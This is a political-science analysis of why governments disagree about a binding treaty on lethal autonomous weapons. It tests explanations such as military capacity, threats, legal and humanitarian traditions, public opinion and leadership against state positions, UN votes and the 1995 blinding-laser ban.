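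Some of the proposed rules would clearly go beyond existing law. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it argues only that realistic combat situations in which their use would be lawful are "difficult to envisage". A government that can envisage one, such as their use inside a fenced and marked military zone, would give up a lawful option by accepting the ban.

JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated their call for a treaty in August and noted that even arms manufacturers had asked for greater legal clarity.

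### Weapon reviews

A weapon review is a state's own legal check of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's members to determine whether using a weapon they develop or buy would break international law in some or all circumstances. Governments that hold the existing-law position rely heavily on these reviews to keep unlawful weapons out of service. If a munition cannot distinguish a military radar from an airport's, the reviewers should reject it or limit its use to places with no airports.

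Reviewers can do this only if they can predict what the weapon will do. Software that keeps learning after approval may no longer behave as it did in tests, and the ICRC says any change in how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review. A review also covers a weapon's normal or expected use and cannot settle whether a particular attack is lawful. New Zealand considers reviews necessary but insufficient, partly because states have no common standards for them and do not have to share the results.

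In its 2024 submission, the Russian Federation also observed that Article 36 sets no procedure and does not require states to publish their findings or inform anyone, but it drew the opposite conclusion, that a common procedure is "unnecessary". It would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice, subject to national security and trade secrets. It would also leave the forms of human control to each state.

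Russia is right about the text of Article 36. But if nobody outside a government can see its reviews, the only check on an unlawful weapon is the judgment of the government that wants it. In a Lieber Institute article, the law scholars Perrin and Zamani call Russia's interpretation expansive and note that others think Article 36 itself implies a need for human control.

Legal reviews of new weapons could be improved without a treaty. In remarks prepared for a panel at the Red Cross movement's international conference, Conroy (2024) rated strengthening reviews and other existing compliance procedures as the easiest improvement. The United States, which has not joined the protocol, has required such reviews since 1974. States that think a treaty is unnecessary should welcome common standards for reviews, because good reviews are one of their main arguments against a treaty. Russia's reluctance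 suggests that it wants to avoid outside scrutiny at least as much as it wants to defend the existing law.

Russia's conduct in Ukraine is a harsher test of its claim that the existing rules are sufficient. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako describes how Russian forces have hunted civilians with fibre-optic drones, whose operators can abort an attack even under jamming. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and civilian casualties from them rose by 120 per cent in a year. IHL already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so these deaths happened because the law was not obeyed or enforced, not because it has a gap. They also weaken the case for human control as a remedy, since the operators already had it and a treaty requiring it would not have stopped these attacks.

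### Membership of Additional Protocol I

Whether a government has joined Additional Protocol I is a useful measure of its attitude to the law of war, because the protocol put the modern rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions into a treaty. ILA American Branch (2015), a text from the American branch of the International Law Association, counts the rules on the conduct of hostilities among the protocol's most important developments. The protocol has 175 members, against 196 for the Geneva Conventions. If a government's willingness to accept binding law explained its position on autonomous weapons, members should tend to support a treaty on these weapons and non-members to oppose one.

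| State | Additional Protocol I | Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed in 1977, never ratified | Opposes | Yes |
| Israel | Not a member | Opposes | Yes |
| India | Not a member | Opposes for now | Yes |
| Turkey | Not a member | No clear commitment | Unclear |
| Pakistan | Signed in 1977, never ratified | Supports | No |
| Kiribati | Not a member | Supports | No |
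| Russia | Member | Opposes | No |
| Britain | Member | Opposes | No |
| Japan | Member | Opposes | No |
| South Korea | Member | Opposes | No |
| China | Member | Supports a very narrow ban in principle | Unclear |
| France | Member | Open | Unclear |
| Germany | Member | Supports | Yes |
| Austria | Member | Supports | Yes |
| Brazil | Member | Supports | Yes |

Six of these states fit the prediction, six do not and three are unclear. The result depends partly on the choice of states, so a second check covers all twelve governments that the Future of Life Institute's guide listed as opponents of a binding treaty in 2025. Three of them (India, Israel and the United States), or 25 per cent, are outside the protocol, compared with about 11 per cent of all states. That difference is in the expected direction, but a random group of twelve states would include at least three non-members about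 one time in eight.

Membership is also an imperfect measure of how a government interprets the rules on attacks. When President Reagan refused to submit the protocol for ratification in 1987, he objected mainly to the status it gave guerrilla fighters and wars of national liberation, issues unrelated to autonomous weapons. The United States accepts many of the protocol's other rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Kiribati has never linked its absence from the protocol to these weapons, and its small island government may have had more urgent priorities.

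### States that share a legal tradition

Countries with similar legal traditions take different positions, which suggests that legal tradition does not cause the disagreement. Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and Australia all have common-law systems. Ireland and New Zealand want binding rules. Britain and Australia oppose them, as Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records. India and Pakistan inherited the same British military law in 1947 and also disagree. Japan drew heavily on German law when it wrote its civil code, but Germany supports a partial ban and Japan wants no binding provisions.

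Domestic legal systems may have little influence on how governments interpret the law of war, so comparing those interpretations directly is more useful. The ICRC lists ten states that have declared that commanders judging proportionality should weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of each part: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Spain. This gives commanders more discretion, particularly with a weapon that makes several strikes. The American military manual takes a similar approach. Yet Belgium and New Zealand belonged to the bloc that pressed for a new protocol in November 2026, while Britain and Australia oppose one.

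Norway and the United States agree about much of the law, and both say the GGE's main task is to clarify how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether to be bound by a shared interpretation of that law. Norway told the UN that it was "agnostic" about the legal form of the result, but that a ban must be binding to be meaningful. The United States concluded that it was too early to negotiate binding rules.

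Governments also do not rely on general law alone for every weapon. Pakistan pointed out that if general IHL were sufficient, the CCW would not need any protocols. The United States and Russia have both joined its protocols on blinding lasers and on mines and booby traps. They can reply that governments had already identified specific problems with those weapons, whereas nobody has yet shown a comparable gap in the law for autonomous weapons. That reply is reasonable, but it can delay a treaty indefinitely because governments can always dispute the evidence of a gap.

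The timing of policy changes suggests that legal opinions often follow political decisions. The United States changed its vote at the UN in 2025, although the relevant law had not changed. Russia has been more consistent. In 2021 it told the GGE that IHL "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for highly autonomous weapons, and it said much the same in 2024, after two years of intensive drone warfare. This consistency could reflect a settled legal conviction or a lasting wish to avoid restrictions.

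The Netherlands is a better example of legal advice influencing policy. Two official advisory bodies, one made up of international lawyers, produced a joint report on autonomous weapons, and the Dutch government set out a new position in a letter to parliament in June 2022. It based its call for a binding protocol on that position. But the report's title paired "the Importance of Regulation" with investment in the weapons, so the lawyers were not arguing only for restraint.

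Law more clearly influences how governments argue. At a GGE consultation in 2025, in den Bosch asked delegates whether IHL always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether people can exercise judgment beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions. Governments that disagreed about a treaty could discuss these questions because they all accepted IHL as the standard. This shared standard probably helped the group agree on a text, but it also favoured proposals that restate existing law over ethical objections, such as the claim that no machine should ever decide to kill a person.

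### Governments that lead humanitarian bans

A small group of governments has led several campaigns to ban weapons on humanitarian grounds. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. All but Norway also joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

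| State | Landmines, 1997 | Cluster munitions, 2008 | Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Wrote the first draft | Hosted talks in Vienna | Hosted a 2014 conference that prepared the way; joined | Sponsors the UN resolutions |
| Ireland | Joined the early core group | Hosted the talks that adopted the text | Co-wrote the resolution that opened talks; joined | In the bloc that wanted a protocol draft by 2027 |
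| Mexico | Joined the early core group | Joined the early core group | Hosted a 2014 conference; joined | In the same bloc |
| New Zealand | Joined | Hosted talks in Wellington | Joined | In the same bloc |
| Norway | Hosted the talks that adopted the text | Began the negotiations | Hosted the first conference in 2013, then stayed out | Wants a CCW protocol; flexible on form |

Governments that have done this several times have the staff, contacts with campaign groups and reputation to do it again. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who organised the 2014 Vienna conference on nuclear weapons, also led the city's 2024 conference on autonomous weapons. In the support condition, this tradition raises r, the value a government places on the norm. But these governments also tend to have little to lose from a ban, since none of the five is a major military power. Either a high r or a low a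 would lead them to support a ban, so their support alone does not show which one matters.

Norway is the most informative of the five because its commitments conflicted. It began the humanitarian campaign against nuclear weapons in 2013, but it belongs to NATO, which relies on those weapons for deterrence, and it then boycotted the treaty negotiations and did not sign. It had been willing to give up its own mines and cluster munitions, which NATO could do without. Norway supports negotiations on autonomous weapons but has been more cautious than the other four. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were among the first sponsors of the 2025 draft resolution, and Norway was not. Its humanitarian tradition seems to influence its policy until a ban threatens its main security arrangements.

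Canada's record suggests that such traditions can fade. It launched the campaign that produced the landmine treaty, known as the Ottawa treaty, and later joined the ban on cluster munitions. But it signed the American draft articles on autonomous weapons and has not taken a leading part in the push for a treaty. Britain, Japan and Australia also joined both earlier bans, and Britain gave up cluster munitions that its army wanted to keep, yet all three oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. Brazil, which stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, was in the bloc that wanted a new protocol.

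Some governments combine humanitarian commitments with an interest in autonomous weapons. In *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, the Dutch ambassador regretted that several European countries had left the mine and cluster munition treaties. The Netherlands is staying in both and has promised nearly $80 million for mine clearance between 2025 and 2030, but the ambassador also spoke of the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities". A government like this can support a ban that still permits most of the autonomous weapons it considers useful, so its humanitarian tradition probably affects whether it wants binding law more than how much autonomy it accepts.

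Kiribati's support for a treaty comes from its experience of nuclear testing. Britain and the United States carried out 33 nuclear tests on two of its islands between 1957 and 1962, before it became independent. In its 2024 submission, Kiribati linked those tests to the danger of machines controlling nuclear weapons, and mentioned popular films in which they launch nuclear strikes. It demanded that nuclear-armed states never allow machines such control. For the treaty, Kiribati adopted the ICRC's proposed bans almost word for word, which it could do without being a party to Additional Protocol I.

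Other countries with a similar history have not all responded in the same way. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons for forty years, was also among the first sponsors of the 2025 resolution. The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, was not one of the first sponsors. It relies on the United States for its defence.

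## Testing the explanations against one another

Kazakhstan and the Marshall Islands may have acted differently because of American protection or because of the size of their foreign ministries. Comparing two countries usually leaves several explanations possible, because countries differ in many ways. Some researchers have therefore tried to weigh several causes together, mostly by collecting data on many states and estimating the effect of each cause while holding the others constant.

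### What comparisons of many states found

Rosendorf (2021), in *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots*, argued that governments that lack the money or technology to build a new weapon, or see little use for it, would rather ban it in advance so that no one has it. Rosendorf tested this on national positions at a single point in time, when about 30 countries supported a ban on autonomous weapons. States with greater financial and technological capacity were less likely to support a ban. Support was more likely among states with a strong humanitarian orientation and among those closely involved in certain arms-control agreements. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support a ban than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two.

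Countries such as Austria and New Zealand value humanitarian bans and also have few autonomous weapons to lose, so either factor could explain their positions. Both factors mattered in Rosendorf's data, which suggests that a humanitarian tradition probably has an effect of its own.

A second statistical comparison tested six possible causes: whether a country was developing autonomous weapons, its record on ethics and human rights, its military requirements, public opinion, its technical capability, and how much it could earn by trading in the weapons. Only military requirements and technical capability had a statistically significant correlation with national positions. The researchers then used these two factors in a model to predict the positions of countries that had not declared one. Such predictions are risky because these countries may differ from those that have declared a position.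 Finland's and Ukraine's reasons for caution, for example, have as much to do with their allies as with their military needs.

The two comparisons produced similar results for capacity but different results for morality, probably because they measured morality differently. A human-rights record describes how a government treats people at home, while a humanitarian orientation describes its foreign policy. Cuba and Egypt were among the first to call for a ban, and neither has a good human-rights record. A measure of human rights would count both as exceptions, but a measure of activity in disarmament diplomacy might not.

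*Welcoming the "Killer Robot"*, Harrison Montoya's 2024 undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the United States, Brazil, China, Russia and Egypt in more depth. It examined their humanitarian beliefs, whether they were democracies, and whether they could develop autonomous weapons in the near future. It found equal support for all three factors and concluded that the countries' decisions were too complex for any one of them to explain.

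Five countries are too few to separate three factors, but the positions of these five best fit one of them, the ability to build the weapons. The two democracies, the United States and Brazil, disagree about a treaty, as do two of the autocracies, Russia and Egypt. According to *The Political Landscape*, Egypt was the third country to advocate a ban. The United States and Russia, which oppose a treaty, are better able to build the weapons than Brazil and Egypt, which support one. China is the exception because it can build the weapons but proposes a ban, although the ban is so narrow that it hardly counts as one.

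### Threats and thirty years of UN votes

The dispute over autonomous weapons is recent and few states have detailed positions on it, so votes on other weapons provide much more data. Risse's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, coded 1,178 UN General Assembly resolutions adopted since the Cold War according to whether they strengthened or weakened arms control. It used each state's votes to measure its support for arms control, then compared that support with the threats the state faced.

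Having a military rival had no significant overall effect. Risse argues that a rival makes a state want more weapons for itself and fewer for the rival, and that these two wishes cancel out on average. The support condition implies something similar, because danger raises both sides of the comparison.

A threat from a major power, by contrast, lowered support for arms control among weaker states but not among other major powers. Risse argues that major powers can shape agreements to suit their own preferences, so a weaker neighbour expects a treaty to restrict it more than its rival. Estonia and Poland, which border Russia and oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, fit this explanation well. The Philippines does not, because it faces a threat from China but does not oppose such a treaty.

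Governments fighting civil wars were slightly more favourable to limits on conventional weapons. Risse estimates that such a state voted more favourably than others on about three of 193 resolutions. Their speeches suggest that they saw arms control as helping them in the conflict. Of 446 speeches by states at civil war, 122 referred to the conflict to justify a position. Of those, 116 mentioned benefits of arms control, such as keeping weapons from rebels, and only 29 mentioned disadvantages for the state's own forces. The West African governments that want a regional ban on autonomous weapons make much the same argument.

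National capability also mattered, though less than one might expect. Risse measured it with an index that combines measures such as population, industry and military strength. By the same conversion as for civil wars, a state with a hundred times another's capability would vote less favourably on about nine of the 193 resolutions on conventional weapons. The effect disappeared for other kinds of weapons. Income per person had no clear effect on votes about any kind of weapon, whereas Rosendorf found that financial capacity lowered support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

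The two studies also conflict over democracy. In Risse's results more democratic states were more favourable to arms control, while Rosendorf found that democracies were less likely than mixed regimes to support a ban on autonomous weapons. They can both be right if support is highest in mixed regimes and lowest in autocracies. If 10 per cent of autocracies, 30 per cent of mixed regimes and 15 per cent of democracies supported a ban (the numbers are invented), a model that tests only for a steady rise or fall from autocracy to democracy would find a slight rise and miss the peak in the middle.

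Most UN arms control resolutions require little of the states that vote for them, and many deal with weapons that democracies gave up long ago. A ban on autonomous weapons, however, would affect equipment that some rich democracies are about to buy.

### Why so few states can settle so little

The main difficulty for every statistical study of this dispute is the small number of open opponents. In January 2026 there were 12, against 127 supporters of a ban and 53 states without a clear position, according to figures from the campaigners' monitoring arm published in Fleck (2026). A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each cause a model tests. By that rule, 12 opponents are enough to test one cause, and the 30 or so supporters that Rosendorf studied would be enough for three. A model with six causes would need 60 cases.

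With so little data, a study can easily miss a real effect. The lack of a significant correlation between governments' positions and ethics, trade or public opinion is therefore better evidence against a very strong influence than against a moderate one.

The possible causes also tend to occur together. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons (Britain, India, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) are among the 12 opponents, or 67 per cent, compared with six of the other 183 states in the count, or 3 per cent. This difference may not be due to military power itself, because states with nuclear weapons also tend to have armed rivals, large defence industries and leaders who expect other countries to listen to them. The Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) blamed the weak outcome of the November 2026 conference on opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and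 Russia, but both are also nuclear powers and permanent members of the Security Council.

Countries that have an advanced industry or a hostile neighbour, but not both, are more useful for testing the explanations. The Netherlands and Spain have advanced industries and no hostile neighbour, and both want binding rules. Palestine and the Philippines face much stronger opponents but can build few advanced weapons, and they also want binding rules. India, Israel, Japan and South Korea have both an advanced industry and a hostile neighbour, and all four oppose a treaty. Opposition therefore seems most likely among states that can build the weapons and expect to need them.

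A model that estimates separate effects for capacity and danger will not capture this pattern unless it also includes their combined effect. There would still be exceptions. Britain and Australia are capable but far from their most likely enemies, and both oppose a treaty. Pakistan has a substantial arms industry and is in constant danger from India, yet it supports a treaty.

Of the 12 opponents, all but India are the United States, Russia or close partners of one of them. Australia, Britain, Estonia, Israel, Japan, Poland and South Korea all depend on American military support to some degree, while Belarus and North Korea are close to Russia. Governments may follow a powerful ally, or they may share its enemies and reach the same conclusion separately. Following an ally cannot be the whole explanation, because only four of NATO's 32 members, including the United States, are opponents.

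Regional groups cause a different problem, because their members' decisions may not be independent. Members consult each other and sometimes sign texts their neighbours drafted. In 2020 Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* counted 30 states that wanted a ban, half of them in Latin America. Sierra Leone spoke for eleven states in 2021, and West African governments adopted a common text in Freetown in 2024. If 15 states adopt one text, counting them as 15 independent decisions makes a model's estimate look almost four times as precise as a single decision would justify. Group diplomacy may also account for part of Rosendorf's finding on mixed regimes, since Latin America and Africa supplied most of the early supporters and have many such regimes.

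When states' positions were recorded also matters. The positions Rosendorf used predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the number of states that campaigners count as supporters has more than quadrupled since. Austria was the only EU member on the 2020 list. Ireland and Belgium, which in November 2026 belonged to the bloc that wanted a protocol drafted within a year, were not on it. A study from that period that classified states only by whether they supported a ban would have grouped them with Russia. The early lists distinguished the first campaigners from all other states, but a list made now would distinguish a small group of resisters, and the reasons some states joined early may differ from the reasons others still resist.

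The studies support capacity as a cause more firmly than any other explanation, because the link appears in data from different periods and with different measures. They give weaker support to humanitarian tradition, and they suggest that the effect of danger depends on who the enemy is.

### Public opinion

Governments might also take their positions from their voters. Campaigners often cite polls, and the best known is Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In December 2018 Ipsos asked 18,795 people how they felt about using weapons that independently select and attack targets. On average 61 per cent were opposed, 22 per cent in favour and 17 per cent unsure. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), a nearly identical survey in 23 countries in January 2017 found 56 per cent opposed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots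 paid for the 2018 survey, but the question described the weapons in fairly neutral terms.

| Country | In favour, % | Opposed, % | Government's position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50 | 37 | Opposes |
| Israel | 41 | 41 | Opposes |
| Brazil | 36 | 46 | Supports |
| China | 32 | 60 | Supports a very narrow ban in principle |
| Mexico | 28 | 64 | Supports |
| United States | 24 | 52 | Opposes |
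| Poland | 22 | 62 | Opposes |
| Britain | 21 | 54 | Opposes |
| Italy | 20 | 58 | Open |

India and Israel fit the idea that public opinion shapes government positions, since their publics were the least hostile to the weapons and their governments oppose a treaty, but the rest of the table does not. Poles were much more opposed than Brazilians, yet Poland resists binding rules and Brazil has campaigned for them. Chinese respondents were more opposed than British ones. Amnesty International responded to the poll by calling the governments that were blocking a ban "totally out of step with public opinion". If that is right, public opinion cannot explain those governments' positions.

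Later surveys show the same gap. About two years after the 2018 poll, another Ipsos survey published by Stop Killer Robots found that 58 per cent of Russians, 55 per cent of Americans and 53 per cent of Israelis were opposed. In October 2019, YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban, and seven in ten said yes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows public favour banning killer robots*.

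The surveys above all took place before the war in Ukraine made drones a daily news item. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last was the least acceptable in every country. Governments in these places disagree about a treaty, but their publics rank the uses in much the same way.

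The belief that AI is good for society was the best predictor of a person's support across the six uses, followed by a general willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI, so danger seems to influence individuals as well as governments. The survey did not examine how opinion becomes policy.

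An experiment can separate reasons that a poll mixes together. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues varied what they told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk that an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target, and about whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries reacted similarly to the risk information, and the kind of enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

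In these four countries, government positions do not match public opinion. The Chinese government says it favours a ban in principle, though its public was the most willing to use the weapons. The American, Brazilian and German governments disagree about binding rules, but their publics gave similar answers. Public opinion has fewer ways to influence policy in China than in the other three countries, so a match was less likely there anyway.

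Public opinion may still restrain governments without explaining why they disagree. Nearly every government promises some form of human control, and almost none openly defends machines that kill without it. Experiments with politicians suggest that some change their views on foreign policy when they see public opinion data. But few voters choose a party because of the wording of a weapons protocol, so ministers who oppose such a protocol face little political risk at home.

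### The change in the American vote

Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing it with other countries, because its geography, laws and allies mostly stay the same. The clearest case is the United States, which voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against those in 2025 and 2026.

The main change between December 2024 and late 2025 that could explain the switch was the president. The American armed forces were as strong as before, China was still the rival, and the text of the law of war had not changed. Polls show no sign that Americans had become keen on the weapons. The largest requests for drone money, the war with Iran and the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 all came in 2026, after the first vote against.

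The wording of the 2026 draft cannot account for much of the difference. An administration of either party might have disliked the draft's request for negotiations, but the United States was one of only five states to vote no, and many governments that doubt the value of a treaty abstained.

A vote on small arms suggests that the change in 2026 was not only about autonomous weapons, and that part of the American resistance that year came from a broader dislike of UN disarmament resolutions. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a resolution from Japan, Colombia and South Africa on the illicit trade in small arms by 178 votes to one, with no abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, as 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026) reported. The committee had adopted such resolutions without a vote from 2022 to 2025.

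That broader attitude explains 2025 less well. The small-arms resolution still passed without a vote that year, but the United States voted against the one on autonomous weapons. The administration apparently objected to the autonomous weapons resolution before it was ready to oppose almost everything in the committee. A plausible reason is that military AI was already central to its plans, but its internal discussions are not public.

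President Trump's first term is a useful comparison because the United States had the same president and much the same rivals. The Assembly held no votes on the subject then, but American diplomats took part in the Geneva talks and in 2019 joined the consensus on the eleven guiding principles. Badell and Schmitt (2022) found in *Contested views?* that the State Department still led American policy in those years and kept to a legalistic approach. They add that the talks were one of the few places where American officials could have active discussions with both China and Russia. Predicting how the United States behaves in these talks therefore requires knowing not only who is president, but also which officials run the policy and whether they see any use in the forum.

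The United States has opposed a binding treaty under all three administrations. Changes in political leadership affected how it voted and how much it cared about appearing cooperative, which is part of r in the support condition. They did not change its estimate of what the weapons are worth, or at least not enough to change its position on a treaty. A future president could restore the yes vote within a year and still refuse to sign anything binding.

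The American vote can also influence other countries. If Israel was following the United States when it began voting no, then one election changed both countries' votes, and a researcher who coded them as independent national decisions would overstate the evidence.

Votes can be a misleading measure of governments' positions. A study that relied on them would have recorded the United States as a supporter in 2024 and an opponent in 2025, although its power, enemies and treaty policy had stayed the same. Any correlation between capacity and opposition would have become stronger for reasons unrelated to capacity.

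### European governments under similar conditions

The members of the European Union provide another kind of test, because causes they share cannot explain why they differ. They have the same trade rules, all belong to Additional Protocol I, and most are in NATO. PAX's *Convergence?* (2019), a report by a Dutch peace organisation, found that all European states recognised a "red line" beyond which more autonomy would be unacceptable. Later, the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* described a common European baseline on human oversight, but differences over the legal instrument and how much autonomy to tolerate.

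Badell and Schmitt traced these differences from 2013 to 2020 through official statements and seven interviews, four with representatives of member states, two with EU representatives and one with a UN representative. The sample is small, and diplomats tend to describe their own government's motives favorably, but the researchers could compare what governments said in Geneva with what officials said about them in Brussels.

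France and Germany are the most useful pair to compare. Both are large arms exporters and NATO allies, and neither borders Russia. In 2017 they jointly proposed a political declaration, which would commit governments without binding them in law, and 28 countries supported it. Germany then called the declaration a "major step" towards binding rules and joined a group of nine states, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, that favoured them. France declined an invitation to join and treated the declaration as the end of the process.

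Badell and Schmitt suggest two reasons why Germany and France differ. Germany worked with outside groups, funding a panel of experts on autonomous weapons and hosting international conferences. In France, the defence ministry led the debate and campaign groups took no part. France was also one of the few members that described military AI as strategic. Law and exports cannot explain the difference, because the two countries are alike in both. France's nuclear weapons and its view of itself as a great power might explain it, as might the fact that its defence ministry wrote the policy.

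The usual explanations give too little attention to who writes the policy. According to Badell and Schmitt, campaigners had the most success in Belgium, where parliament asked the government in 2018 to work for a binding ban. No obvious difference in power, danger or law between Belgium and the Netherlands or Denmark explains why Belgium moved early. Austria supported a ban from the start, which Badell and Schmitt attribute to its image of itself as a good international citizen that starts and maintains disarmament agreements.

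The gap between France and Germany has narrowed since. Both signed on to the joint working paper of November 2025, and France says it will negotiate measures before settling the form of the instrument. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations* (2026), a 60-word summary of a Guardian report, names France and Germany among the governments that resisted being bound at the November 2026 conference. If that is accurate, Germany has become more cautious than its earlier statements suggest, and the war in Ukraine would be an obvious reason. But such a short, second-hand account is weak evidence against Germany's declared support for a prohibition.

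Danger explains more at the EU's eastern edge. Estonia and Poland were the only two of the 27 members on the 2025 list of states that opposed a binding treaty, and both border Russia. Five EU members do, so two members picked at random would both border Russia only about one time in 35. The result is striking, but those odds somewhat overstate the evidence, since anyone who studies a list for long enough will find some pattern in it. The other three members that border Russia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania, were not on the list.

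Badell and Schmitt report that Poland and Hungary had already moved closer to the American position in 2020. Poland's move therefore began before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, to which it is usually attributed. Fear of Russia is a poor explanation for Hungary's move, because Hungary does not border Russia and had friendlier relations with Moscow than most EU members did. Both governments were on good terms with the Trump administration at the time. For Poland, relations with Washington and fear of Russia would both favor the American position, because Poland relies on American protection against Russia.

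The European case also shows how a group can hide its members' views. When EU diplomats in Geneva wanted a joint commentary on the guiding principles, Austria opposed it because it wanted a ban and worried that an EU label would create mistrust among the other regional groups it hoped to win over. An EU text would also have had to suit the EU's most reluctant member. A researcher who saw only that the EU had no common position might conclude that Austria and Poland had blocked it, but could not tell whether their reasons were the same or opposite.

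### Results by explanation

The table compares each explanation with the three kinds of evidence. An explanation passes the last test only if its proposed cause changed when the American vote changed.

| Explanation | Many states compared | EU members compared | American vote, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military power | Passes: support for a ban falls as capacity rises | Mixed: fits France, but not Germany or Estonia | Fails: capacity hardly changed |
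| National status | No direct test | Partly passes: fits France | Unclear |
| Threats | Mixed: military requirements matter, but having a rival has no overall effect on arms-control votes | Partly passes: both opponents border Russia, but so do three members that were not opponents | Fails: the main rivals were the same |
| Arms industry | Fails: trade potential does not predict positions | Fails: France, Germany, Italy and Spain export arms and accept some rules | Fails: the largest drone requests came later |
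| Military culture | No direct test | Unclear: the defence ministry led the debate in France | Fails: too slow to change in a year |
| Legal tradition | No direct test | Fails: the same protocol binds all members | Fails: the law did not change |
| Humanitarian tradition | Mixed: one study finds an effect, another finds none for ethics and human rights | Passes for Austria | Fails: too slow to change in a year |
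| Public opinion | Fails: no significant correlation | Fails: Poles oppose the weapons, their government opposes a treaty | Fails: no sign of a reversal |
| Political leadership | No direct test | Partly passes: Poland and Hungary moved towards the Trump administration | Passes for the vote, fails for the position on a treaty |

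## Where governments have agreed on limits

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but all three have joined a ban on blinding lasers that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus in 1995. Governments have since agreed on principles for autonomous weapons, declarations about military AI, and statements that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The laser ban is the only one of these agreements that is binding and the only one that clearly ended a weapons programme.

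### Blinding lasers

The ban covers lasers that burn the retina, which some armies hoped to use against enemy soldiers from hundreds of metres away. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973 and tried again with Switzerland in 1986. The ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested states objected in 1986 and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

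Governments that wanted blinding lasers argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one. Human Rights Watch replied in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while a blinded soldier never does. It added that an army would probably go on to shoot the soldiers it had blinded.

By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding soldiers was lawful. China had taken no position. That spring, in a leaflet at an arms fair in the Philippines, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" that would "injure or dizzy" enemy eyes. Doswald-Beck thinks the advertisement helped the campaign by convincing ministries that the weapons were real and would spread.

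The US Army had its own version, the Laser Countermeasure System, which clipped onto a rifle. On 31 August 1995 the Pentagon approved a contract for fifty prototypes. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry, under pressure from Human Rights Watch and 51 members of Congress, prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and backed negotiations. Perry's wording protected only "unenhanced vision", so it did not cover a soldier looking through binoculars, which concentrate the beam on the retina. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had drafted the wording this way to save its existing programmes.

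In October, one day before the CCW conference adopted the protocol, the Pentagon announced that it had cancelled the rifle laser. The Army had spent $23 million on it and planned to spend $17 million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. A Pentagon spokesman said the weapon was of little real value and needed a backpack so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else.

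People who worked on the programmes had also told Human Rights Watch that they thought the lasers would add little on a battlefield full of accurate long-range weapons. Their view matters because an official who has just cancelled a weapon has reason to belittle it, and the Army had planned to buy about 2,500 of these lasers. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding any.

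The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently, even if blinding is only one of their functions. Much of its wording came from the Pentagon's policy. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, report that the United States prevailed in a closed meeting on the final text. Britain had warned that a stricter rule would force it to restrict range-finders, making its other weapons less accurate. The protocol therefore exempts blindness that results incidentally from legitimate uses of lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification, so members may still make and store the weapons.

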